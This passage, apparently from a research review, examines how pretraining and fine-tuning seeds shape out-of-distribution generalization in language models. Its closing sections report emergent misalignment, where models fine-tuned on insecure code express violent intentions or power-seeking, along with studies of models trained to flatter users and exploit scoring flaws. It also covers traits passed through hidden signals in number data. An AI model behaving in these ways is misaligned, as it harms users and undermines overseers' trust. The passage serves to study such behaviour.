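The city models give their answers as text, so their fine-tuning seed changes only the order of the data. This might make the variance within checkpoints lower than BERT's, but probably not by much, because Dodge and colleagues found nearly the same spread when they kept the output layer's starting values fixed.

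Data order alone can also have a large effect out of distribution. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) reports five fine-tuning runs for each of several image models, which differed only in the order of the training examples. For one of the pretrained models, four runs did well on all three out-of-distribution tests and the fifth did much worse. For another, the split was three to two. So a strong effect of fine-tuning can appear even when only data order varies, and the weaker effect among the city models isn't simply a consequence of leaving out the output layer.

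A more serious limitation is that Yang and Park scored each model by its highest cross-group accuracy during fine-tuning, even though the models often got worse afterward. In one comparison, two checkpoints with peaks between 0.30 and 0.40 finished at 0.25 to 0.27. In another, a checkpoint from the group with peaks of 0.40 or above finished no higher than 0.23. A developer without a cross-group test wouldn't know when to stop fine-tuning and might well end up with the lower score. The pretraining share of the variation could be higher or lower for final scores, depending on whether the decline varies more between checkpoints or between runs from the same checkpoint.

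These are tiny models in an artificial world, so the 74% can't be carried over to a language model trained on ordinary text. The more general finding, that seeds can decide how a model generalizes without affecting its ordinary accuracy, is not limited to maps. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), Li, Kaufmann and colleagues trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses. A model could succeed on the training data either by checking that the parentheses were properly nested or by counting whether there were equally many of each kind. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary examples. On strings where the two rules disagree, models with two or three layers followed one rule or the other depending on their settings and seeds. Li and colleagues trained these models in a single round, so the experiment can't show how much of such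 a difference would remain after fine-tuning.

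## Experiments that change what pretraining left in the model

Pretraining accounts for 74% of the variation among the city models, but this figure doesn't show which differences between their checkpoints are responsible. The good checkpoints might contain better maps of the world, or they might differ in something unrelated to maps, such as how strongly their weights respond to new training. To find out, Yang and Park altered the models' internal activations and measured cross-group accuracy after fine-tuning.

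They worked mostly with the activations after the fifth of the six layers, where the model represents each character as 128 numbers. A linear formula fitted to these activations estimates where each city lies. Maps of these estimates differ markedly from seed to seed, with differences that appear early in pretraining and persist.

### Supplying the true map

In one experiment, the models received every city's true coordinates throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear formula turned each city's two coordinates into 128 numbers, which the model added to its activations at the last digit of the city's number before every layer except the first. Across six pretraining seeds and four fine-tuning seeds per condition, cross-group accuracy averaged 0.90 with coordinates and 0.17 without them.

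The added coordinates also mark each city as a single object, which might help on its own. Yang and Park therefore trained a third set of models with shuffled coordinates, which gave each city a consistent but wrong location. These models learned the within-group task nearly as well (0.87, against 0.97 with true coordinates and 0.93 with none), but their cross-group accuracy stayed at 0.17, so the cross-group improvement with true coordinates came from the correct geometry.

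The score of 0.90 isn't comparable with those of the 278 ordinary models, because this experiment used separate code, slightly different pretraining tasks and a different training schedule. The models with true coordinates also read locations from the supplied numbers instead of working them out, and their accuracy fell to chance or below when Yang and Park removed the numbers at test time. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary checkpoints differ in the quality of their maps.

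### Copying a good checkpoint's activations

The next experiment used only what models had learned for themselves. Yang and Park took one of the three best checkpoints as a teacher and trained poor checkpoints to reproduce its layer-5 activations, a procedure they call representation distillation. It adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

penalty = λ × average of ‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

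Here h₅(x; θ) stands for the layer-5 activations that a model with weights θ produces on text x. The penalty is the squared distance between the two models' activations, and λ, normally 2, sets its strength. The teacher's weights stay fixed. The procedure has two stages:

1. The poor checkpoint continues pretraining on ordinary pretraining statements with the penalty added. It sees no fine-tuning examples.
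2. The model is then ready for fine-tuning on within-group angles, with the penalty still in place.

For comparison, Yang and Park instead penalized the difference between the two models' next-character probabilities. This is behavior distillation, the more usual way to train one model to imitate another. The table gives cross-group accuracy for two poor checkpoints. A run counts as generalizing if its accuracy is above 0.205.

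| Treatment | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.096 | 0.075 |
| Behavior distillation | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| Behavior distillation, five times the weight | 0.110 | 0.104 |
| Representation distillation | 0.280 | 0.271 |

Behavior distillation cut the divergence between the two models' probabilities by more than half for one recipient and by more than three quarters for the other. But the models had agreed on the most likely next character 81% of the time before distillation, and agreement rose only to 83% and 84%. Poor checkpoints already predict pretraining text much as good ones do, so they learn little from being trained to match a good one's predictions.

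The contrast between representation and behavior is less sharp than it sounds. If a six-layer model perfectly reproduced the teacher's layer-5 activations on all text, its first five layers would compute the same thing as the teacher's. Representation distillation therefore copies most of the teacher's computation, including anything in layer 5 unrelated to maps. The distillation result shows that the cause lies in what these layers compute, but the evidence that geometry matters comes from the coordinate experiment.

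Yang and Park also ran the procedure with parts left out. Each figure below is from a single run, except the figure for the full procedure, which is an average over four fine-tuning seeds.

| Procedure | First recipient | Second recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Extra pretraining without the teacher | 0.10 | – |
| No first stage; fine-tuning held near the model's own activations | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| First stage, then ordinary fine-tuning | 0.20, falling to 0.13 | 0.10 |
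| First stage, then fine-tuning held near the activations it produced | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The same, with the target updated at intervals | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Full procedure | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Only the full procedure passed the threshold, which counts against the simplest explanation, that good layer-5 activations are all that makes a checkpoint good. Good checkpoints generalize under ordinary fine-tuning without a teacher, but the recipients lost most of their gain, or never had one, once the teacher was removed. Either the first stage copied the activations imperfectly, or good checkpoints have some further advantage that preserves their representation during fine-tuning. Even the full procedure closed at most about three fifths of the gap to the teacher, which belonged to the group scoring 0.40 or above.

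The results held across different pairings of teacher and recipient. When one good teacher was used with eight recipients, seven recipients' scores rose from 0.07–0.15 to 0.27–0.35, and the eighth reached 0.20. In a larger experiment with a shorter procedure, Yang and Park used 274 checkpoints as teachers for one recipient. All of them raised its score above the original 0.07, and the best raised it to 0.32.

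The recipient's score had a correlation of 0.70 with the score its teacher reached when fine-tuned with a penalty on changes to the teacher's representation. But in another comparison, with 29 teachers and three recipients, the recipients' gains had a correlation of −0.21 with the teachers' scores after ordinary fine-tuning. With so few teachers, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.2, so a strong positive relation is unlikely. The pretraining share of 74% describes ordinary fine-tuning. The distillation results therefore identify something in the checkpoints that matters for generalization, but they don't show that it accounts for most of that 74%.

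### Maps that fine-tuning did not join

Representation distillation also worked on the comparison models, which never passed the threshold after ordinary fine-tuning. Their pretraining data never related an American city to one elsewhere. These models learn one map for American cities and another for cities elsewhere, and their data contain little information about how the two maps fit together.

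Yang and Park tested whether models with two separate maps only lacked the right data. They trained these models further on all seven pretraining tasks, now with statements that mixed the groups, before fine-tuning them on angles. The two maps spread into each other but didn't merge. Cross-group accuracy averaged 0.11, and none of the 25 runs passed the threshold.

Representation distillation from a teacher with normal pretraining raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.32, while behavior distillation from the same teacher left it at 0.08. The fine-tuning examples still never mixed the groups, so the ability to relate them must have come from the teacher's activations. A network of this size can evidently hold a joint map, although later training on mixed statements didn't produce one. Longer or different training might, since the zero successes in 25 runs rule out a success rate above 11% only for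 Yang and Park's procedure.

### How fine-tuning fits the task without generalizing

Most of the 278 ordinary models learned within-group angles well, whether or not they could answer mixed questions. Yang and Park suspected that fine-tuning rewrites a poor representation until it fits the training examples. A model with one coherent map wouldn't need this. Because the cities don't move, it could leave the map unchanged and learn only to calculate a new kind of angle from it. A model with a poor map can instead adjust its activations so that its within-group answers are correct. The training examples never cover how the Americas fit together with the rest of the world, so they don't correct that part of the map.

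The weights give some support to this. Models that generalized better changed less during fine-tuning, with a correlation of −0.40. In the input embeddings and the first five layers, the best models changed 5% to 15% less than typical ones. The sixth layer and the output weights changed about equally in all models.

For a more direct test, Yang and Park fine-tuned all the models again with a penalty for moving away from their own layer-5 activations. They updated the target at the start of each of the 48 rounds of fine-tuning, so the penalty slowed the change without permanently tying the model to its starting point. Within-group accuracy had been near 0.89 for most models. With the penalty, it ranged from 0.86 down to 0.10, the score a model would get by always giving the most common angle. So many models had been able to learn the training task only by changing their representation quickly.

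Models that still learned the task under this restriction also tended to generalize. The correlation between within-group and cross-group accuracy was 0.67, up from 0.51 under ordinary fine-tuning. The increase is moderate and unlikely to be chance (p = 0.001). Within-group accuracy accounts for 45% of the variance in cross-group accuracy with the restriction and 26% without it.

Restricting fine-tuning helps only some checkpoints. Yang and Park took four checkpoints that had scored 0.10 to 0.23 after ordinary fine-tuning and applied increasingly strong penalties to keep their activations near the original ones. Two of them, including one whose score had peaked above 0.40 before declining, rose to between 0.30 and 0.40, while the other two stayed near chance. The best of the four also forgot less, with its error on the pretraining distance task falling from 435 to 183 map units, but the other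 three showed no such improvement. In a separate comparison, too strong a penalty pushed two good checkpoints below their usual scores, so a failure under restriction doesn't by itself prove that a checkpoint has a poor map.

### Predicting which checkpoints will generalize

If map quality decides the outcome, some measurement of the map should predict it. Yang and Park tried several summaries of the layer-5 activations, including how well a linear formula recovers the coordinates within and across groups, how many dimensions the activations effectively use, and how far apart the two groups lie. None had an absolute correlation above 0.16 with cross-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Pretraining loss had a stronger correlation, at −0.41, but only two of the 27 models with the lowest loss were among the 15 that reached an accuracy of 0.30.

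The best predictor came from the fine-tuning task itself. Yang and Park gave each frozen checkpoint 2,500 angle questions and fitted a linear formula to predict the answer from its activations just before it would respond. The 27 checkpoints where this formula worked best included seven of the 15 good ones, while a random choice would include one or two. But they missed the other eight, and the formula's performance had a correlation of only 0.32 with cross-group accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Restricting fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.64, which is consistent with the idea that ordinary fine-tuning overwrites part of what the checkpoint contains.

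Restricted fine-tuning can serve as a test of whether a model generalizes. About 95% of the time, a randomly chosen model that generalized had higher within-group accuracy under the restriction than a randomly chosen model that didn't. The test needs no cross-group questions, but it does need a fine-tuning run. It also doesn't identify which feature of the representation makes the task learnable, and Yang and Park acknowledge that they haven't found one.

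### The same test in Pythia

To see whether distillation also works in models trained on real text, Yang and Park used two sizes of Pythia, the language models in the PolyPythias collection. They invented 400 people, 60 cities and 20 countries. The fine-tuning text stated which city each person lived in and which country each city was in. For 240 of the people, it also included a question about which country the person lived in, along with the answer. Yang and Park then tested the models on that question for the other 160 people. Guessing would score 0.05, and the models scored zero before fine-tuning.

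With a single fine-tuning seed, accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across the ten models with 160 million weights and from 0.30 to 0.54 across those with 410 million. There is slight evidence that fine-tuning noise is the smaller source of this variation. When Yang and Park repeated the fine-tuning of three weak models that had first scored about 0.21, 0.30 and 0.39, the models averaged 0.22, 0.28 and 0.37. Three models are far too few to calculate how much of the variation comes from each source.

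They then fine-tuned the weak models with a penalty that pulled their activations toward those of a model from a stronger pretraining seed. As a control, they pulled each model's activations toward their original values.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Pulled toward own activations | Pulled toward stronger seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million weights, layer 10 of 12 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
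| 410 million, first recipient, layer 16 of 24 | 0.28 | 0.36 to 0.37 | 0.36 to 0.40 |
| 410 million, first recipient, layers 20 and 22 | 0.28 | 0.34 to 0.42 | 0.47 to 0.56 |
| 410 million, second recipient, layer 16 of 24 | 0.37 | 0.42 to 0.47 | 0.44 to 0.49 |
| 410 million, second recipient, layers 20 and 22 | 0.37 | 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.48 to 0.55 |

The ranges cover two teachers and three penalty strengths, with four fine-tuning seeds for each combination. At layers 20 and 22, every distilled run beat every control run in 22 of 24 combinations. Behavior distillation again did little, even though the recipients' next tokens (words or pieces of words) matched the teacher's 92% to 96% of the time afterward.

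Only deep layers gave a clear gain over the control. In the smaller model, layer 2 added nothing. In the larger one, an early trial at layers 8 and 12 did no better than the control, and at one setting it did much worse (0.28 against 0.40). That trial used much stronger penalties than the later ones, so its results don't separate the effects of depth and strength. Layer 16 is better evidence that depth matters, because Yang and Park tested it at the same strengths as layers 20 and 22 and it still added little.

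As in the city models, the gains don't explain the differences under ordinary fine-tuning. Yang and Park chose the two larger teachers for their scores under restricted fine-tuning, 0.48 and 0.47. The first had scored only 0.30 with ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient, but its activations raised that recipient's score to between 0.47 and 0.51 at the deep layers. So Pythia checkpoints can contain something useful that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make use of. The experiment doesn't show whether this also makes some pretraining seeds do better than others in ordinary use.

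### Different solutions from one checkpoint

Pretraining can't explain why the hundred BERT models of McCoy, Min and Linzen differ on HANS, because they all started from the same checkpoint. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined how the weights of these models relate to each other. They took two fine-tuned models with weights θ_A and θ_B and blended them in different proportions:

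θ_α = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

If the two models have found versions of the same solution, the blends should fit ordinary MNLI examples about as well as the originals do. If they have found different solutions, the loss may rise in between. The height of this barrier is the largest value, over all α, of

loss(θ_α) − [α × loss(θ_A) + (1 − α) × loss(θ_B)]

Models without a barrier between them lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss is low throughout. Juneja and colleagues measured the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair of models, then grouped the hundred models by these values. The grouping used only MNLI data, but it also separated the models by their behavior on HANS. The table gives average accuracy. Its HANS column covers the word-overlap pairs whose hypothesis doesn't follow from the premise.

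| Group | Models | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger basin | 88 | 84.4% | 30.1% |
| Smaller basin | 12 | 83.9% | 9.6% |

The twelve models in the smaller basin seem to treat sentences as unordered sets of words. This difference in strategy explains their results better than lower overall quality would. They were slightly worse on MNLI, and relative to the spread within the larger basin, the MNLI gap is the wider of the two. But they tended to do better on another part of HANS, where the misleading shortcut depends on recognizing phrases. A model that ignores sentence structure can't use that shortcut.

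The published means and standard deviations imply that a model's basin accounts for only about 29% of the variance in these HANS scores. Most of the remaining variance is among the 88 models in the larger basin, whose scores have a standard deviation of 11 points.

Juneja and colleagues found similar evidence by changing the fine-tuning procedure. They first trained the new output layer alone, with the rest of BERT frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole model. The first step has essentially one best solution, so all the runs began full fine-tuning with similar output layers. The clear division into basins disappeared, but the distribution of HANS scores shifted only slightly. The random initialization of the output layer probably helps determine which basin a run enters, though other differences between runs remain.

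Juneja and colleagues also followed models during fine-tuning on QQP, a task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing. Models near the edge of the smaller basin sometimes moved to the larger one, but those near the center of the smaller basin became more firmly settled there, so more training wouldn't move them out.

The checkpoint may still influence which basins a run can reach. RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but was pretrained for longer, did better on HANS and showed no clear basins. A new pretraining seed might likewise change how often fine-tuning ends up in each basin, but Juneja and colleagues couldn't test this because they had only one BERT checkpoint. The connection between basins and generalization may also differ by task. *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, a 2026 paper on models fine-tuned in different languages, found no barrier between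 English and other-language versions of a model for inference and question answering, but did find one for mathematics.

### Traits that depend on the starting checkpoint

Fine-tuning data can affect a model differently depending on its starting checkpoint, even in ways unrelated to the data's apparent content. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on 10,000 of these sequences. The copy named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%, although its fine-tuning data contained only digits and punctuation.

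The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student were different models. Preferences did transfer in both directions between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same initial weights.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose teacher and student start with the same weights, and the teacher takes a small training step εd, where d is a direction and ε a small number. Let J be the matrix of the rates at which the outputs on some input change with each weight. The teacher's outputs then move by about εJd. A student trained to match them under squared error takes a step proportional to JᵀεJd, and the inner product of this step with d is

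dᵀJᵀεJd = ε‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at a right angle to it, whatever the inputs are about. Unless it moves at exactly a right angle, a small enough step also improves the student on whatever loss the teacher was trained to reduce. If the two start with different weights, the gap between their outputs mainly reflects that initial difference, and the argument fails. The theorem explains why such transfer is possible but not how strong it will be, because it covers one small step on full outputs, while the experiments used many steps on filtered samples.

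The models that Cloud and colleagues compared differ in much more than their seeds. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) repeated the number experiment with versions of Pythia-160M that differed in initial weights, data order or both. They had to pretrain some of these themselves because the public models meant to differ only in initial weights had been reset to the original weights after the first step. The gain in the table is the rise in the student's probability of naming the teacher's animal, compared with a control student. The median covers only students that beat every control.

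| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Cloud and colleagues had concluded that the effect occurs only when teacher and student have the same base model or closely matched ones. The Pythia results show that a shared checkpoint isn't strictly necessary, but a new pretraining seed removes nearly all of the effect. Much of the effect disappeared even when Tang and colleagues tried to repeat Pythia-160M's original pretraining with the same seeds, using eight processors instead of 32. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

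Results for models from different families are similar. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer through numbers between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found slight transfer. After training on a Qwen model's numbers, a Llama student named the cat in a few percent of its answers, compared with 57% to 80% for a Qwen student.

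Tang and colleagues got a different result when students learned from the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its numbers. Preferences then passed between different pretraining seeds in every condition, and sharing a checkpoint gave no consistent advantage. Behavior distillation in the city models also matched output probabilities, but it failed. The two results need not conflict, because a fondness for bears shows directly in the probability of the word "bear". In a related test, transfer fell sharply when Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from the comparison. The city models' ability to answer mixed questions after later fine-tuning showed much less in their predictions of pretraining text.

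## Studies that vary one seed at a time, and newer language models

Most studies of random seeds either fine-tune a single checkpoint many times or pretrain several checkpoints and fine-tune each of them once. These designs take less compute than a full grid of pretraining and fine-tuning seeds. Almost all the evidence about seeds in models larger than BERT comes from these designs or from tests of pretrained models without fine-tuning.

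### Subtracting the fine-tuning noise

Repeated fine-tuning of one checkpoint estimates the within-pretraining variance, W, at least for that checkpoint. When researchers instead pretrain several times and fine-tune each checkpoint once, the resulting models differ in both seeds, so the variance of their scores estimates the total, B + W, even if a paper calls it pretraining variance.

The variance of the pretraining runs minus the variance of the fine-tuning runs is an estimate of B. For example, if the standard deviation is 5 points across the pretraining runs and 4 points across the fine-tuning runs, the estimate of B is 25 − 16 = 9. The standard deviation between checkpoints is then 3 points, and the pretraining share is 9 / 25 = 36%.

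This estimate assumes that the one checkpoint is typical, but it may not be, since some of Yang and Park's city models were much more sensitive to the fine-tuning seed than others. The estimate is also very imprecise when there are few runs. With ten runs in each experiment and normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the share excludes zero only if the standard deviation across pretraining runs is at least twice that across fine-tuning runs. With three runs in each, it must be more than six times as large. Even if pretraining accounts for half of the variance, three runs in each experiment will give a negative estimate of B one time in three.

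Three runs are too few to estimate even one standard deviation precisely. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a model with 35 billion weights three times using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7. The model reasoned in Greek every time, but the rate at which it failed to give an answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%.

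A few runs can also miss an occasional failure. In the RoBERTa experiment with five fine-tuning seeds, accuracy on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ had a standard deviation of only 0.24 points. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (Bui, Savova and Wang, 2025), a later version of that study, used ten seeds and found a standard deviation of 7.35 points. One failed run could explain the change, because nine runs at about 85.5% and one at 61%, close to the score for always giving the more common answer, would produce the published average and standard deviation.

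Bui and colleagues also used LoRA to fine-tune a newer model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters. Its accuracy varied less than RoBERTa's on 10 of 12 tasks, but its runs agreed with each other on individual examples more often than RoBERTa's on only 8. The two models differ in size, design and fine-tuning method, so it isn't clear which difference made the scores steadier.

### Vision-and-language models and DNA models

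*Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* (2020) repeats fine-tuning in one experiment and pretraining in another. It covers five models that extend BERT to images, all pretrained on the same 2.77 million captioned images. In the first experiment, the researchers pretrained each model once and fine-tuned it ten times on each of two tasks: finding the object that a phrase describes, and judging whether a sentence is true of a pair of images. The standard deviation of the scores averaged 0.3 points. In the second experiment, they pretrained each model ten times and fine-tuned each checkpoint once on each of those two tasks and two others. Scores could vary by more than 1 point on several tasks.

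The 1-point figure for pretraining is a range and the 0.3-point figure for fine-tuning is a standard deviation, so their ratio doesn't show that pretraining matters over three times as much. The highest and lowest of ten normally distributed scores are on average about 3.1 standard deviations apart, so fine-tuning noise alone would produce a range of about 0.9 points. Ten fine-tuning runs from one checkpoint often spanned a range of 1 point or more. These figures are therefore compatible with the pretraining seed having a small effect or none.

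The model LXMERT showed a much larger gap when it had to find the right caption for a picture. Its first pretraining run scored 10 points below the average of all ten, far more than the usual fine-tuning noise on the other tasks. But the researchers did not repeat the fine-tuning for caption retrieval, so the cause could be a bad pretraining run or a bad fine-tuning run. LXMERT also learned more slowly than the other models and varied the most, so longer pretraining might have reduced its spread.

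The design probably understates the effect of a completely new pretraining seed. Every run started from the same BERT checkpoint, and the seed changed only the data order and the initial values of the added layers. The results therefore exclude differences that arise when BERT itself is pretrained again, like those among the MultiBERTs.

All but one of the tests were in-distribution. The exception was a contrast set, made by slightly editing ordinary test examples so that the correct answer changes. LXMERT lost around 15 points on it, and the models that had been clearly better on the ordinary test fell to about LXMERT's level. *Multimodal Pretraining Unmasked* plots the contrast-set scores for both experiments but doesn't give their standard deviations, so the pretraining share cannot be calculated for this test, where it would be most informative.

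Satter, Islam and Islam (2026) do report both spreads as numbers in *Pruning DNA Sequence*. They trained language models on DNA and, to save computing time, removed sequences that a model already predicted well. To check whether the results were stable, they fine-tuned one checkpoint with three seeds, then pretrained three times and fine-tuned each checkpoint once. The table covers the five combinations of model and benchmark that have both spreads for the same version of their method. Scores are correlations between predicted and true labels, multiplied by 100. The last column applies the subtraction described above.

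| Model and pretraining data | Benchmark | SD, three fine-tuning seeds | SD, three pretraining runs | Estimated pretraining share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNABERT-2, many species | GUE | 0.29 | 0.28 | −7% |
| DNABERT-2, human | GUE | 0.36 | 0.50 | 48% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | GUE | 0.40 | 0.25 | −156% |
| Nucleotide Transformer, human | NT-18 | 0.14 | 0.38 | 86% |
| HyenaDNA, human | Genomic Benchmarks | 0.31 | 0.34 | 17% |

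Two of the five estimates are negative, and even the 86% estimate doesn't establish an effect, because 0.38 is less than three times 0.14. Summing the variances over all five rows gives a share of 25%, with an interval from zero to about 80% if the rows are independent and equally variable. The rows are not quite independent, because two of them use the same pretrained models.

Satter and colleagues used these spreads to judge their method's gains, which reached 1.2 points. The largest standard deviation in any of their repeated experiments was 0.6 points. The total variance is the right measure for this purpose, so it doesn't need to be divided between the seeds.

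### Ten pretraining seeds in Pythia

When a pretrained model is tested without fine-tuning, there is no fine-tuning noise to subtract. Van der Wal and colleagues tested the 50 PolyPythias models this way, using multiple-choice questions on science, everyday reasoning and similar subjects. Among models of the same size, average accuracy was generally consistent across seeds.

The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

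κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They compared each model with the seed 0 model of the same size and found a kappa of about 0.5 at the end of training. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, this means two models choose the same answer about 62% of the time. A new pretraining seed therefore changes more than a third of the answers while leaving accuracy almost the same. Many of these questions were hard for such small models, though, and answers close to guesses change easily.

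Agreement peaked early in training, at a kappa of about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 of the 143,000 steps, then fell to 0.5 by about step 10,000 and stayed there. This may be because language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is, which is the same for every seed, and diverge as they begin to use context.

Van der Wal and colleagues also looked for outliers, using four tasks on which all the models did better than guessing. Only two of the 50 models had a final accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both had 410 million weights, and they were the only models whose loss jumped suddenly during pretraining. The chance of picking those same two models at random is 1 in 1,225, so the jumps probably affected their accuracy. Both outliers are among the ten models of this size that Yang and Park fine-tuned on two-fact questions, so they may account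 for some of the range in those results.

Small classifiers trained on the models' representations recovered grammatical and other linguistic information about equally well for every seed. This is compatible with the large differences among the city models, because there too, how well a linear formula could recover the cities' coordinates hardly predicted whether a model would generalize after fine-tuning.

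Scores on gender bias tests varied much more between seeds than accuracy did. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that this comes more from unreliable tests, with too few or poorly written items, than from real differences in bias. If they are right, the same problem could affect the BERT results on Winogender and STS-B, where the differences between checkpoints also looked large.

The BERT studies can rule out part of this explanation, because models from the same checkpoint had similar bias scores. If the scores varied only because each model answered a few items erratically, two models from the same checkpoint would differ as much as two from different checkpoints. The PolyPythias study has only one final model per pretraining seed, so it doesn't allow this comparison.

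But an unreliable test can also produce stable differences between checkpoints, since a checkpoint may have learned stereotypes that apply only to Winogender's 60 occupations. The BERT studies therefore show that pretraining seeds affect how models treat these occupations, but they give much weaker evidence that some seeds produce more biased models in general. One could check this directly by splitting the occupations in half and seeing whether the checkpoints most biased on one half are also most biased on the other.

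### Swapping instruction data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, compared the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning in larger models. They tested for 32 cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgment that psychologists first described in people. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model how much money to allocate, in one version directly and in another after asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%. The bias score is the difference between the model's answers to the two versions, scaled to lie between −1 and 1.

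They fine-tuned OLMo-7B and T5-11B with LoRA, using three seeds for each model and the instruction data that its developers had used to turn it into an assistant. Bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on a test of factual knowledge did. For some biases, one seed gave a score near zero and another a much higher one. Bias scores averaged over the three seeds had a correlation of 0.49 with those of the developers' own fine-tuned model for OLMo, and 0.59 for T5.

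Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the instruction datasets so that each pretrained model was trained on each dataset, again with three seeds. They treated each fine-tuned model's 32 bias scores as a point in space and used the silhouette score to test whether the points grouped by pretrained model or by dataset. The score is near 1 when points lie much closer to their own group than to the other, and near 0 when the groups overlap.

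| Grouping | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| At random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

The pretrained model clearly matters more than the instruction data, and grouping models by instruction data does little better than grouping them at random. Models based on Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned showed the same pattern. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases come mainly from pretraining, but a silhouette score of 0.104 is low, and models with the same pretraining were only 11% closer together than models with different pretraining. Squaring the distances and applying the formula for disagreement between models attributes roughly 21% of the variation to the pretrained model and 7% to the instruction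 data. Most of the variation would then come from fine-tuning seeds, particular pairings of model and data, and noise in the tests.

This experiment compares two pretraining recipes, not two pretraining seeds. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size, architecture and training text, and the experiment uses only one checkpoint from each recipe. Some of the difference in their behavior may come from their seeds, but there is no way to tell how much. Because of the cost, Itzhak and colleagues did not pretrain any models.

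### Models that become misaligned after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow task sometimes changes a model's behavior in unrelated situations. After training on code with security flaws, some models express violent intentions or a wish for power in conversations that have nothing to do with code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is an out-of-distribution effect by definition, and it can depend on the fine-tuning seed.

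In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with two seeds each. For each seed, they trained one copy of the model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Another language model rated the completions from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure copy scored than the secure one for the five models with a statistically significant difference on at least one seed.

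| Model | Weights | Seed 100 | Seed 200 | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06 | seed 200 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29 | seed 200 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00 | seed 200 |

With only seed 100, Schreiber and Goldstein would have counted two susceptible models out of 12, and with only seed 200 they would have counted five. These counts exaggerate the difference between the seeds, because a result can narrowly miss statistical significance. The effect of 0.99 in Llama-3.1-70B was not significant, while the effect of 1.00 in Qwen3-30B-Base was. For the five models in the table, the effects under the two seeds differed by 0.85 points on average.

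Seed 200 had the larger effect in all five models. If the seeds were interchangeable, the same seed would have the larger effect in all five one time in 16. Each seed may have put the training examples in the same order for every model, and one order may encourage misalignment more than the other. Two seeds are too few to confirm this.

The seed also affected when misalignment appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learn to write insecure code before they become misaligned, so developers can often avoid misalignment by stopping training early. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 of 40 with seed 100 but at step 12 with seed 200, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

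*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) trained models to flatter users, exploit flaws in how their work is scored, or misbehave in other ways. It used five fine-tuning seeds for models with 7 to 20 billion weights but only one for models with 70 billion, because of the cost. Experiments on misalignment therefore tend to have the fewest repetitions for the largest models, where Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect most consistently.

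Other studies vary the pretraining data, so, like the comparison of OLMo and T5, they test the effect of the training recipe rather than the seed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) trained four models under different pretraining conditions, some of which made the models better behaved at first. All four still became misaligned after fine-tuning on each of three harmful datasets. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used a synthetic setting to control how much of the pretraining data followed the misaligned version of a task. The amount had little effect on how widely misalignment spread from an easy task, but it seemed to affect the spread from a harder one.

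Schreiber and Goldstein worked with released models, and no published misalignment study seems to fine-tune several checkpoints pretrained with different seeds. The existing results show that a new fine-tuning seed can change whether a test detects misalignment, but not whether a new pretraining seed would do the same.

### The largest models with repeated pretraining

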